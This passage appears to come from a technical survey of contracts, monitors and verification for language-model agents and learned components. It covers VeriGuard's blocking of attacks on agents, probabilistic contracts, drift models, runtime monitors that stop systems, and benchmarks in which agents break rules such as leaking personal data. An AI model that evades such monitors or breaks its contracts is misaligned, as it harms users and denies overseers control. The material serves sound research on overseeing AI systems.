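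These results support precise policies written as code, but the benchmark can't show what verifying them adds. A language model that judged each action directly, without policy code, also stopped every attack. It interfered more with the agent's work, with task completion of 51.5% for Gemini and 68.3% for Claude. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added formal verification.

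The response to a violation greatly affected both task completion and attack success. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan gave 62.1% completion, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Explaining the violation and blocking the offending tool call gave 63.3% completion and no successful attacks.

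VeriGuard also did well on two tests of access control. It made no errors on questions about hospital records. On web tasks, its accuracy was between 95.1% and 97.2%, and it mostly erred by blocking permitted actions.

The proof in VeriGuard covers less than a proof in PC2. It shows that the policy function meets its postcondition, but not that the actions it permits have safe effects. It also relies on the user to confirm that the generated conditions are the right ones. While the agent is running, a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text. The instructions for VeriGuard's policy writer include an example in which the agent wants to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson". The expected output lists the second recipient as "dona@example.com", an address that appears nowhere in the text. A verified policy would then give the correct verdict on an address the model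 had guessed. In PC2, the Airlock runs the call with exactly the input in the proof, so such an error can enter only through the recorded facts, for instance where an expert supplies one.

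## Contracts that hold with a measured probability

A monitor or a proof gate can enforce the clauses that a program can check. The summariser's contract has one other clause, which requires the documents to support every sentence of the summary. Whether that clause holds depends on the language model. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a faithful summary on one run and an unfaithful one on the next. Some researchers conclude that such a component's guarantee can hold only with a certain probability, and that this is enough. Engineers already build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail, provided they know how often the parts fail.

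### Adding a probability

Contracts with probabilities are older than language-model agents. Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay (2011) developed them in *Probabilistic Contracts* for systems whose behaviour is partly random. Hampus and Nyberg (2024) extended the approach to computers that control machinery in *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*. The basic idea, as Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, is that executions which satisfy the assumption also satisfy the guarantee with a stated probability. In symbols,

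P(G | A) ≥ p

Without the condition "given A", the literal translation of the set formula would be P(G ∪ ¬A) ≥ p, which a component can satisfy mainly because its assumption fails. Suppose A holds in one run out of ten, and the component breaks G in half of those runs. Then P(G ∪ ¬A) is 0.95, but P(G | A) is only 0.5.

For machinery, engineers can often calculate p from a known model of the noise, such as sensor noise. Nobody has such a model for a language model's errors, so engineers have to estimate p by counting successes and failures.

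### What the probability ranges over

The extraction agent in the refund example assumes that the order amount lies between 0 and 500. Suppose it meets its guarantee on 99% of typed letters and 80% of handwritten ones. It then succeeds on 97.1% of all letters if nine in ten are typed, but on 89.5% if only half are, even though the agent and the set of permitted inputs are the same. A probabilistic contract must therefore specify a distribution of inputs, such as "letters in the same mix as those received in March", as well as the set of permitted inputs.

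A stricter contract could require probability p for each permitted letter separately. The probability would then range only over the model's random choices, and the contract would also protect the customer with the worst handwriting. But testing it would require running the agent many times on every permitted letter.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows how much the input distribution can matter. In one experiment, an agent handed its work on retail and finance tasks to another, and ordinary code scored both. Mistral Small broke its contract on 37.2% of 6,000 tasks when its input came from another copy of itself, and on 5.9% of 1,901 tasks when its input came from Grok 4.5. The tasks came from the same generators, but changing the upstream agent changed the inputs Mistral Small received.

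Bhardwaj and colleagues attach a scope to every certificate of reliability. The scope lists the distribution of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of the agents, and the certificate applies only within it. Most conclusions about attacks fall outside this scope because an attacker chooses the inputs. The success rate on ordinary letters is weak evidence of how the agent will handle letters written to deceive it.

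### Hard and soft constraints

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, February 2026) is the best-developed proposal for language-model agents. Each contract covers a whole session. Its preconditions must hold at the start, and its constraints on the agent's state and actions apply at every step. Constraints are hard or soft. A single breach of a hard constraint, such as revealing personal data, breaks the contract. The agent may violate a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, for a while if it then recovers. The contract can specify how to recover, for example by identifying the broken constraint in a new prompt and having the model try again.

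Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that hold at step t of a session with T steps. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if, given the preconditions,

P[C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T] ≥ p

P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p

Here δ is the share of soft constraints that may fail at any time, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may always have one constraint broken. If two fail at step 5, at least nine must hold again by step 8.

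Bhardwaj describes the soft condition as a bounded form of liveness, though its deadline makes it a safety property. The condition also allows frequent breaches. With k = 1, an agent that is rude in every other reply satisfies it, as long as the last reply is polite. A limit on the total number of breaches would prevent this.

### Why session length matters

The hard condition applies to the whole session, so it is much harder to guarantee for long sessions than for short ones. If an agent meets every hard constraint with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 200 steps without a breach with probability 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. Reaching 0.99 over 200 steps would require a breach probability of at most about 1 in 20,000 per step.

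Steps in a session usually aren't independent, because the model reads what it wrote earlier. If breaches cluster in a few sessions, more sessions have none. If each step meets the contract with probability 0.999, the probability that a 200-step session has no breach can be anything from 0.80, if no session has more than one breach, to 0.999, if every session with a breach has one at every step.

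Recovery can help with soft constraints. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, so it gets through the session without a violation only 36.6% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the probability of an unrepaired violation is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per step. The probability that the session has no unrepaired violations is then at least 1 − 100 × 0.0005 = 95%.

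Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but this compares an exact probability with a lower bound. If the steps are independent, the exact probability with recovery is 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95.1%, which also decays exponentially, but about twenty times more slowly. Recovery is still a large benefit, though not for hard constraints, since an agent can't take back personal data once it has revealed them.

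For safety-critical uses, Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99. A service with 10,000 sessions a day could leak personal data in 100 of them and still meet its contract. If a program can detect such a breach in advance, it's better to block the action. A measured probability is more suitable for a clause like faithfulness. If a company knows that 5% of its summaries contain an unsupported sentence, it can decide whether to pay someone to check them.

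### The drift model

Bhardwaj also wants to predict how far an agent's behaviour moves away from its contract during a session. The drift score D(t) lies between 0 and 1. It combines the share of constraints the agent is breaking with a measure of how much its recent mix of actions differs from a reference mix. Bhardwaj assumes that drift follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

The term α increases drift at a constant rate. The term −γD represents enforcement of the contract, which reduces drift faster when drift is larger. The last term adds random noise. The first two terms cancel at D = α/γ, which is the long-run mean. If α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1 per turn, the long-run mean is 0.2. An agent that starts at zero then has an expected drift of 0.2(1 − e^(−0.1t)), or about 0.13 after 10 turns and 0.19 after 30. Doubling γ would halve the long-run mean to 0.1.

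The theorem about the long-run mean follows from the equation, so it applies to real agents only if their behavior fits the equation. Its condition that γ exceeds α only keeps the mean below 1, which is a weak guarantee because the score can't exceed 1 anyway.

To test the model, Bhardwaj fitted its average curve to sessions of 12 turns with four language models.

| Model | Fitted γ per turn | Fitted long-run drift | Highest drift observed |
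|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.169 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.349 | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.144 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.21 | 0.259 | 0.264 |

According to the paper's abstract, contracts keep long-run drift below 0.27, but that number matches the highest drift observed within 12 turns. The fitted long-run values are higher for three of the four models. They are also very uncertain, because with γ = 0.02 an agent's drift moves only about a fifth of the way to its long-run level in 12 turns. Two of the fits gave exactly 0.500, perhaps because the fitting procedure didn't allow higher values.

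Another problem is that the equation predicts expected drift will rise fastest at the start and then level off, whereas GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled by turn 12. The experiment also can't show that the contract reduced drift, because Bhardwaj computed no drift score for sessions without a contract.

### The first evaluation

The full evaluation included 1,980 sessions. In the main experiment, seven models from six companies gave financial advice in six-turn sessions. Each model ran 30 sessions with a contract, whose rules were in the model's prompt, and 30 without one. GPT-4o-mini, also one of the seven models, judged each reply against 12 constraints.

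In the most prominent result, the system detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with a contract, depending on the model, and 0 to 0.3 without one. Bhardwaj argues that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, much as a test suite reveals existing bugs. But the system can't detect violations in a session without a detector, so a difference in live detection would show very little.

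The figures for the sessions without a contract come from running their recordings through the evaluator afterwards, which makes the result harder to explain. If the evaluator checked the same constraints for both sets of sessions, the agents without a contract broke far fewer of them, and the contract seems to have made behaviour worse. If it checked different constraints, the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Bhardwaj's explanation would require the evaluator to find roughly as many violations in the recordings as in the sessions with a contract, but it found almost none.

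The paper also reports hard compliance of 88–100% under contract, but this is the average share of hard constraints that the agents met, not p. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest figure, 88.2%, and averaged 4.23 hard violations per session. It may have had almost no clean sessions, but Bhardwaj doesn't report how many. Even 30 clean sessions out of 30 would establish only that a model's p is at least 0.90, with 95% confidence.

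Comparing hard compliance with and without a contract is more informative, because the same judge scored both. The contract raised compliance from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other five models, most already close to 100%, showed no significant change. The system recorded hard violations but did not try to correct them, so the improvement probably came from the rules in the prompt.

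Recovery rates varied widely by model. In the 12-turn sessions, a corrective prompt succeeded every time with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only 50% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B and 17% with Mistral Large 3. A designer therefore can't assume that one model's recovery rate applies to another.

A further experiment removed parts of the contract one at a time. Removing recovery left the average drift and the number of soft violations unchanged to every reported digit for all four models. That is surprising if the sessions were separate, as the paper states, because the models' replies are partly random. The result also does not support the idea that recovery reduces drift.

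### Three layers for a care robot

Bensalem and colleagues (May 2026) are more concerned with when each guarantee can be checked. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns the instruction into a plan, and three layers of checks apply to it.

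| Layer | Information available | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the caregiver's role and the home's policies | The plan carries out the request, visits only authorised rooms and breaks no policy | Rejects a plan that omits the water or enters a room during rest hours |
| Operational | Also the sensor readings of the building | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits speed in a dim corridor |
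| Functional | Also the robot's movements as they happen | The robot collides with nothing and limits its force, and any violation triggers a correction or a safe stop | Stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor |

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The operational layer can assume that the plan is authorised, because the user layer guarantees it. The functional layer can assume that the building is in a certified condition and that the robot keeps to the speed limit. Its calculations of safe movements are valid only under those conditions. Reports travel in the other direction. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports the obstacle, and the user layer can produce a new plan.

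Every guarantee has a probability, even where an ordinary program makes the decision. The operational layer always gives the same verdict on the same estimate of the building's state, but the estimate may be wrong. As an illustration, Bensalem and colleagues give the user layer a 0.95 probability of success. They assume 0.94 for the operational layer when the user layer has succeeded, and 0.96 for the functional layer when both have. Multiplying the three gives 0.857 for the whole system. The 0.95 draws on tests of other systems, including AgentSpec with its simulated household robot. The scope rule that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose would not allow any certificate to use that figure.

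### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no safe design can have fewer than three layers. They argue that a check can't use information that doesn't exist yet. Before the robot has observed anything, a building where Room 15 is free and one where it is closed look the same, so no check at that stage can tell whether the visit is allowed. Similarly, two runs with the same plan in the same building may differ in whether the robot bumps into someone, and only a check during the movement can prevent a collision. They then consider each way of merging two layers and conclude that every merged design either misses a requirement or contains the three stages inside a single component.

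The second possibility weakens the claim considerably. A single program that made the three checks at the right times would count as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so the argument is more about when the checks happen than how many components there are. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden boundaries make it harder to test each stage separately. That is a good reason to separate the stages, but it doesn't make separation necessary for safety.

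The case against merging the user and operational layers also has a gap. The paper requires approval of the plan before any observation because physical actions are hard to undo, but that only justifies requiring approval before any action. The robot could read its sensors while standing still, check the plan and the building together, and then move. Two stages would be enough, one before the movement and one during it. An exception is when the observation itself needs permission, as with a camera in a bathroom, one of the paper's examples.

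Sometimes approval before observation isn't even possible, as with the request to cancel Sophia Silva's reservation, whose ambiguity only a search could reveal.

An agent that only calls tools has no movement to control, and it receives new information with every tool result, so the number of checks depends on the task. The part of the argument that still applies gives designers a sensible rule, which is to check each clause after the relevant facts are known and before the action it governs.

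### How long an estimate remains valid

Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments and acknowledge that estimating the probabilities is an open problem. The usual statistical formulas assume independent observations from an unchanging source, but each step in an agent's trace depends on the ones before it. Some statistical methods can handle such dependence, but according to the paper, nobody has yet adapted them to guarantees that span several layers.

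Counting whole sessions avoids part of this problem. Bhardwaj's p is the probability of a clean session, and sessions that start afresh and share no memory can be nearly independent even if their steps are not. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 299 sessions without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, and showing that p is at least 0.999 takes about 3,000. Estimating p to within one percentage point at the same confidence, whatever its value, takes 18,445 sessions by a standard formula.

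A team may watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes a mistaken certificate more likely. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that lets the team stop early while limiting that risk. Suppose the team wants to show that an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success, and halves it after each failure. For an agent that succeeds exactly 80% of the time, the expected score stays the same, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the chance of success, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 80%, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds even if the sessions aren't independent. The team can therefore check the score after every session and issue a certificate as soon as it reaches 20, which takes at least 26 successes.

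Such a certificate describes the agent's past performance. Under this method, later results never cancel a certificate, so in one test it remained in force through 340 consecutive failures. An operator who wants to know whether the agent still works has to start a new test.

A new test is also needed whenever the operator changes the model. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the contract's clauses stay the same, but all the probabilities have to be estimated again. The same applies if the customers change or if another agent starts to supply the input.

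Repeating the measurements can be cheap. The six-turn sessions in Bhardwaj's main experiment cost less than one cent each, so 299 of them would cost about two dollars. Long sessions cost more, and so does any clause that a person has to assess. A model can assess those clauses instead, but scoring more sessions won't correct the model's mistakes.

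## Verifying or training the learned component itself

A measured probability shows how often a component has met its contract on inputs like those in the test. Some researchers hope to go further by proving from a network's structure that it meets a contract, or by training it until it does, so that the guarantee no longer depends on a guard. This work has gone furthest in control systems for aircraft and cars, where the networks are fairly small and engineers can state exactly which outcomes are unsafe.

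### Proving parts of a small network

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives contracts for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One version uses 45 neural networks with 300 hidden units each. Each network receives five numbers (the distance, direction and heading of the other drone, and both speeds) and recommends one of five actions, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn.

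Verifying even a simple network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore looked for small regions of inputs where the network was likely to behave consistently. They took about 2.7 million inputs with known answers and grouped neighbouring inputs that had the same answer. A solver then tried to prove that the network gives this answer everywhere in the region. It succeeded for 125 regions, and for another 52 it proved that the network never gives a particular wrong answer. One of the resulting contracts is

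|x − c| ≤ 0.28 → label(x) = clear of conflict

where x is the list of five scaled inputs, c is the centre of the region, and |x − c| is the sum of the five differences. The left side is the assumption and the right side is the guarantee.

The proof covers every input in the region, including untested ones, but nothing outside it. The system therefore needs a program that checks each input and switches to a fail-safe action if no proof applies. This is a serious limitation for cameras. In the paper's other example, a car must stop within three seconds of a red light. The brakes do this if the network reports "red", but the network's contracts cover only images close to known ones, so the proof for the whole car covers only those images.

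### Leaving the network out

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, took the opposite approach and computed what the rest of the system needs from the network. Their example is an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

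Let M₁ be the controller and the plane, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the safety property. The whole system satisfies P if M₁ satisfies P under an assumption A and M₂ satisfies A. An algorithm finds the weakest A under which M₁ satisfies P, which admits every network that keeps the plane safe and no others. It begins with a model of M₁ in which the network may report anything. It marks the states that violate P, works backwards to find the reports that lead to them, and forbids those reports. The result is similar to the quotient in the refund example, which gave the loosest contract for a missing part. The calculation doesn't use the network, so it isn't affected by the network's size.

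The coarsest model has three positions and three headings, which makes nine possible estimates. Suppose the plane is to the right of the line and points right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and a right turn would turn it too far, so it must turn left. The controller turns left on three of the nine estimates:

- right of the line, pointing right
- right of the line, pointing straight ahead
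- on the line, pointing right

All three estimates are acceptable, although only one is correct. According to the error rates in the paper's model of TaxiNet, the estimate in this situation is exactly right about 31% of the time but leads to a left turn about 74% of the time. A contract derived from the system's needs can therefore be much easier to meet than one that requires accuracy.

The calculation is also fast. The coarsest model of M₁ has 99 states, and the algorithm took less than a tenth of a second to produce an assumption with 7 states. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states, and the algorithm took 82 seconds to produce an assumption with 301 states.

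Someone must still show that the camera and the network satisfy A. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model everything a camera might see. Instead, they use the assumption as a monitor. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it checks a stricter assumption about the sequence of estimates alone. For instance, if the plane starts on the line and an estimate makes it turn right, the next estimate must make it turn left. This works because every command has exactly one effect in the model, so the monitor can calculate the position from the commands. On a real taxiway, wind or a wet surface could make that calculation wrong.

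When an estimate breaks the assumption, the monitor stops the plane. Using TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of such a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. They suggest training the network on the looser requirements, but haven't tried it. The method therefore still relies on a guard, like ContrAgent, but an algorithm derives the guard's rule from a model of the system, so nobody has to list the dangerous outputs.

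### Proof, test and assumption in one argument

An engineer may be able to prove one component's contract but only test another's. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such evidence. The engineer can prove a component's contract in Lean, test it in simulation, or assume that it holds with a stated probability. The tool composes the contracts using Pacti and records which evidence supports which conclusion.

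ScenicProver computes a lower bound on the probability that a tested contract holds. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, however their failures are related. For example, bounds of 0.96 and 0.99 give 0.95 for the pair. A run that violates a contract's assumption counts as a success, so the bounds are on P(G ∪ ¬A), not P(G | A).

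The main case study is a car that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the car ahead. It uses the median reading of three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned network, has no guarantee. If two readings are within a given error of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the third reading is. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove that the distance estimate is accurate whenever the radar's and laser's conditions hold, without knowing anything about the camera.

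These conditions hold in 35% of the simulated situations, so the tool can run all its tests in the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, it established that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing without the manufacturers' guarantees gave a bound of 91.55% in the same time, and both figures have 99.8% confidence. The combined method took 15 minutes to exceed the 91.55% bound. In a second study, of a drone that flies along a wall, the proof covered 53% of the situations, and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

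The improvement comes from what the engineers know about the conventional parts. It doesn't show that anyone can verify a learned part. The simulation modeled the camera by adding a small random error to the true distance, so it didn't contain a learned part. But the design is practical for parts that change often. If the company retrains its camera, it has to repeat the tests but not the proof for the 35%, which doesn't depend on the camera.

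### Training agents to meet contracts

A contract can also be a training target. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) apply this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. In one example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze by the rules of chess. They must press floor plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Each step, such as pressing the blue plate, has its own contract with a time limit and a required probability of success.

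The training program assigns each contract to an agent, trains the agent for a while, and measures how often it succeeds. If progress is poor, the program may choose another agent or another way of completing the task. After about 940,000 training steps, the king pressed the first yellow plate only 1% of the time, so the program switched the team to a different route.

Klukas and Neary prove that their method can divide a team task into small automata, one for each step, which together allow exactly the same sequences of events as the original. They also prove that if every agent meets its contract, the team meets the combined contract. An agent meets its contract only if it succeeds with the required probability from every state in which its step could begin. This condition is strict, but it lets each agent start wherever the previous one finished. If a task takes six steps, each with a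 success probability of at least 0.97, the team completes it with probability at least 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83.

To check whether the trained agents meet their contracts, the program estimates each probability from 128 trials with sampled starting states. This gives an average, but the contract refers to the worst case. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that these estimates are not certified bounds. Even 128 successes in 128 trials would show only that the average is at least 97.7%, with 95% confidence. The trained teams succeeded in all final evaluations on three benchmarks, with five training runs on each.

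The agents were simple learners in small grid worlds, and each stored its experience in a table instead of a neural network. Only one step could be in progress at a time, and the theory assumes that idle agents don't interfere. Other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train, but they used neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the contracts saved. To train language-model agents this way, a designer would also need an automaton for the task and a reliable test of when each step is complete.

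### What carries over to language models

Assumption generation could apply directly to a language model whose output is one of a few labels. Suppose a model marks each refund request "pay", "reject" or "ask a person", and an ordinary program does the rest. An engineer could compute which sequences of labels keep total refunds within a budget without analysing the model. Free text has too many possible values for this, unless the engineer can sort them into a few groups by their effect on the system.

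So far, proofs about the model itself cover only small cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Running such a model on every possible list would establish its accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with K. There are already about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues instead worked out how the weights carry out the task and used this to prove lower bounds on accuracy with less computation.

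"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on small models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds on performance. Small errors in the weights, with no apparent pattern, were a major obstacle. A short proof can't describe each error, so it has to allow for the worst case, and these allowances add up.

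Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied formal verification to parts of real language models, mainly GPT-2, which dates from 2019. To interpret a model, researchers often train a simpler network to reproduce the values at one of its layers. The simpler network has "features" that people can label, such as one that responds to mentions of disease. Ladner and Althoff wanted to know how well this stand-in matches the model when someone replaces words with synonyms. Let f(h) be the model's values, g(h) the stand-in's values, and H a set of internal states that includes those the synonyms produce. The aim is to find the smallest δ such that

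|f(h) − g(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H

where the bars denote the largest difference in any single value. A verifier gives an upper limit for δ, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower one.

The differences in GPT-2 were substantial at every layer and larger in later layers. Training the stand-in for layer 6 with the verifier's results reduced the proven upper limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the twenty most active features were certain to remain in the top twenty after a change of wording. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. These bounds apply to the stand-in's accuracy, not to the text the model writes.

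Ladner and Althoff propose extending the method to a whole model through what amounts to a chain of contracts. Each block of layers would assume that its input lies within certain ranges and guarantee that its output lies within the ranges the next block assumes. So far the ranges don't fit together. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the ranges they could handle were about five times too small. They have verified stand-ins for single layers in larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B, but their verifier can't yet handle any of these models as a whole.

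### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can guarantee some properties of a model's output without any proof about its weights. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a given grammar before the program picks one. This can guarantee that the extraction agent's reply contains a field called "amount" with a number in it. If the program already has the order amount x, it can also restrict that number to the range from 0 to x.

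Constraining the reply to a grammar guarantees its form but not its content. An amount copied from the wrong line of the letter can still satisfy the grammar. A constraint can also hide a problem. The code of STORM, a research assistant, treats a lower-case "no" as approval. Allowing the model to answer only "Yes." or "No." would prevent that mistake, but a model that would otherwise have refused to answer would then have to give one of these two answers, and the program couldn't detect the problem.

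Even the guarantee of form is only a safety property. The grammar ensures that the text so far can still become a valid reply, but not that the model will finish it. If the model reaches its token limit before it writes the closing bracket, the reply is invalid even though the grammar allowed every token.

### What training alone achieves

For many clauses, developers have neither a proof nor a grammar, so they rely on the model's training. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works for a common kind of obligation. Tools often return something that the agent must use later, before a deadline and without changing a character. For example, a cloud service may issue a web address that opens a private file for 30 seconds and stops working if anyone alters the address.

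Wang and colleagues call this an observation contract and write it as (o, t₀, τ, π), where o is the item, t₀ the time of issue, τ its lifetime, and π a test that returns 1 for an exact copy. An agent that submits the copy o′ at time t′ complies if

t₀ ≤ t′ < t₀ + τ and π(o′) = 1

The benchmark has 33 tasks. In one of them, three addresses expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds and each download takes 8 seconds, so the agent has to start with the one that expires first. A program with a simulated clock checks every request. Wang and colleagues ran 38 model variants three times on each task. Like the prompted agents on SOPBench, these agents had no monitor to block their mistakes.

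| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.7% |

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had the same initial training on text and differ only in their later training. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on 12 tasks and better on 3, so the drop is probably not due to chance. It was largest on the tasks that mainly require exact copying, where the average score fell from 80% to 47%. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 was only four runs out of 99.

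Two of the paper's other conclusions are less secure. Wang and colleagues argue that models learn to comply during later training, because all the models without it scored 0%. But those models hadn't learned the format for calling tools, so they couldn't begin the tasks. The paper also reports that more capable models are worse at waiting when a service limits their requests, with success falling from 80% for GPT-4o to 0% for GPT-5, but its results table gives one success in three for both models.

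When GPT-5.1 repeated 42 failed runs, it succeeded in 6 without a hint, in 8 with a correct description of its error, and in 5 with a wrong one. These differences are too small to show that the correct description helped.

Some of the tasks may be better suited to a program. Wang and colleagues' task-by-task results for 14 models include four tasks that no model ever completed, although a scripted solution completes them all. One of the four requires the agent to reproduce an 8,192-byte address from earlier in the conversation. Wang and colleagues recommend that the harness store such items and give the agent a short name for each. The harness then inserts the exact address, so the clause about copying no longer depends on the model, although the agent would still have to act before the deadline.

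Developers have released much stronger models since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the 77.8% figure does not reflect what current models can do. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 still matters to anyone who relies on training to meet a contract, because a component can meet a clause before an upgrade and break it afterwards, even if the new model is better at most other things.

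## The case that a learned component has no specification to meet

A monitor, a proof, a measured probability and a training target all need a written clause. Sceptics object that people use learned components mainly where nobody can write one. In their view, a language model may well meet a contract about recipients or token budgets, but such a contract leaves out the work the model is there to do.

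### Missing specifications

The software engineering researcher Christian Kästner made this argument in 2020 by comparing machine learning with requirements engineering, the work of determining what a software system should do. A programmer normally writes code to meet a specification, whereas a machine-learning team trains a model to generalise from examples. The trained model is therefore the nearest thing the team has to a specification. The team can discover that the model isn't what people wanted, but it can't check whether the model meets its specification, because no separate one exists. El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020), in the seminar slides *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, draw the practical conclusion that if the implementation is correct and the result is still wrong, the model may be the wrong one.

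D. Sculley and colleagues at Google similarly wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning exactly when software logic can't express the desired behaviour without outside data.

A short program with no language model in it could meet every clause of the summariser's contract that anyone knows how to check. It could read the named documents, copy whole sentences from the start of the first one until it reached 200 words, and deliver the result. This program would meet G1 to G5, because it reads only the named documents, sends one message of the right length, uses no tokens, and copies every sentence from documents that therefore support it. It would fail only G6, which requires the summary to tell the user what they wanted to know, and G6 has no agreed test.

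Sculley and colleagues also gave a reason to doubt that a learned component's contract would last, which they summed up as "changing anything changes everything". A model mixes its inputs, so when one input changes, retraining can alter the weight it gives to all the others, and nobody can improve one part in isolation. Language-model agents have a similar problem. In Huyut's simulated bank, a model's results depended on its harness, and GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 at copying text exactly. Contract theory lets a team replace one part without rechecking the others, but only if the other parts' contracts still hold after the change.

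### Proofs, models and the world

An older objection applies to written and learned components alike. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out that every program works with a model of the world that leaves some facts out. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets a specification written in terms of that model, but no proof can show that the model fits the world. Smith's example is an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 when its radar had detected the rising moon. The system could have processed every radar echo as its designers intended and still raised the false alarm, because they had not allowed for the moon.

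Michael Jackson, who studied software requirements, and Pamela Zave expressed the relation as a formula:

D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification of the machine, and D is the set of assumptions about the surroundings that connect the two. The formula means that R follows from D and S together. Jackson applied it, in simplified form, to an Airbus that ran off a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993:

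- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.
- S: the software enables reverse thrust exactly when the sensors report that the wheels are turning.
- D: the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.

The wheels slid on the water without turning, so D was false. The software met S, but the pilots still had no reverse thrust when they needed it. In an assume-guarantee contract, D belongs to the assumption. Writing D down lets people question it, but doesn't make it true. The proofs in PC2 likewise depend on accurate tool models and records.

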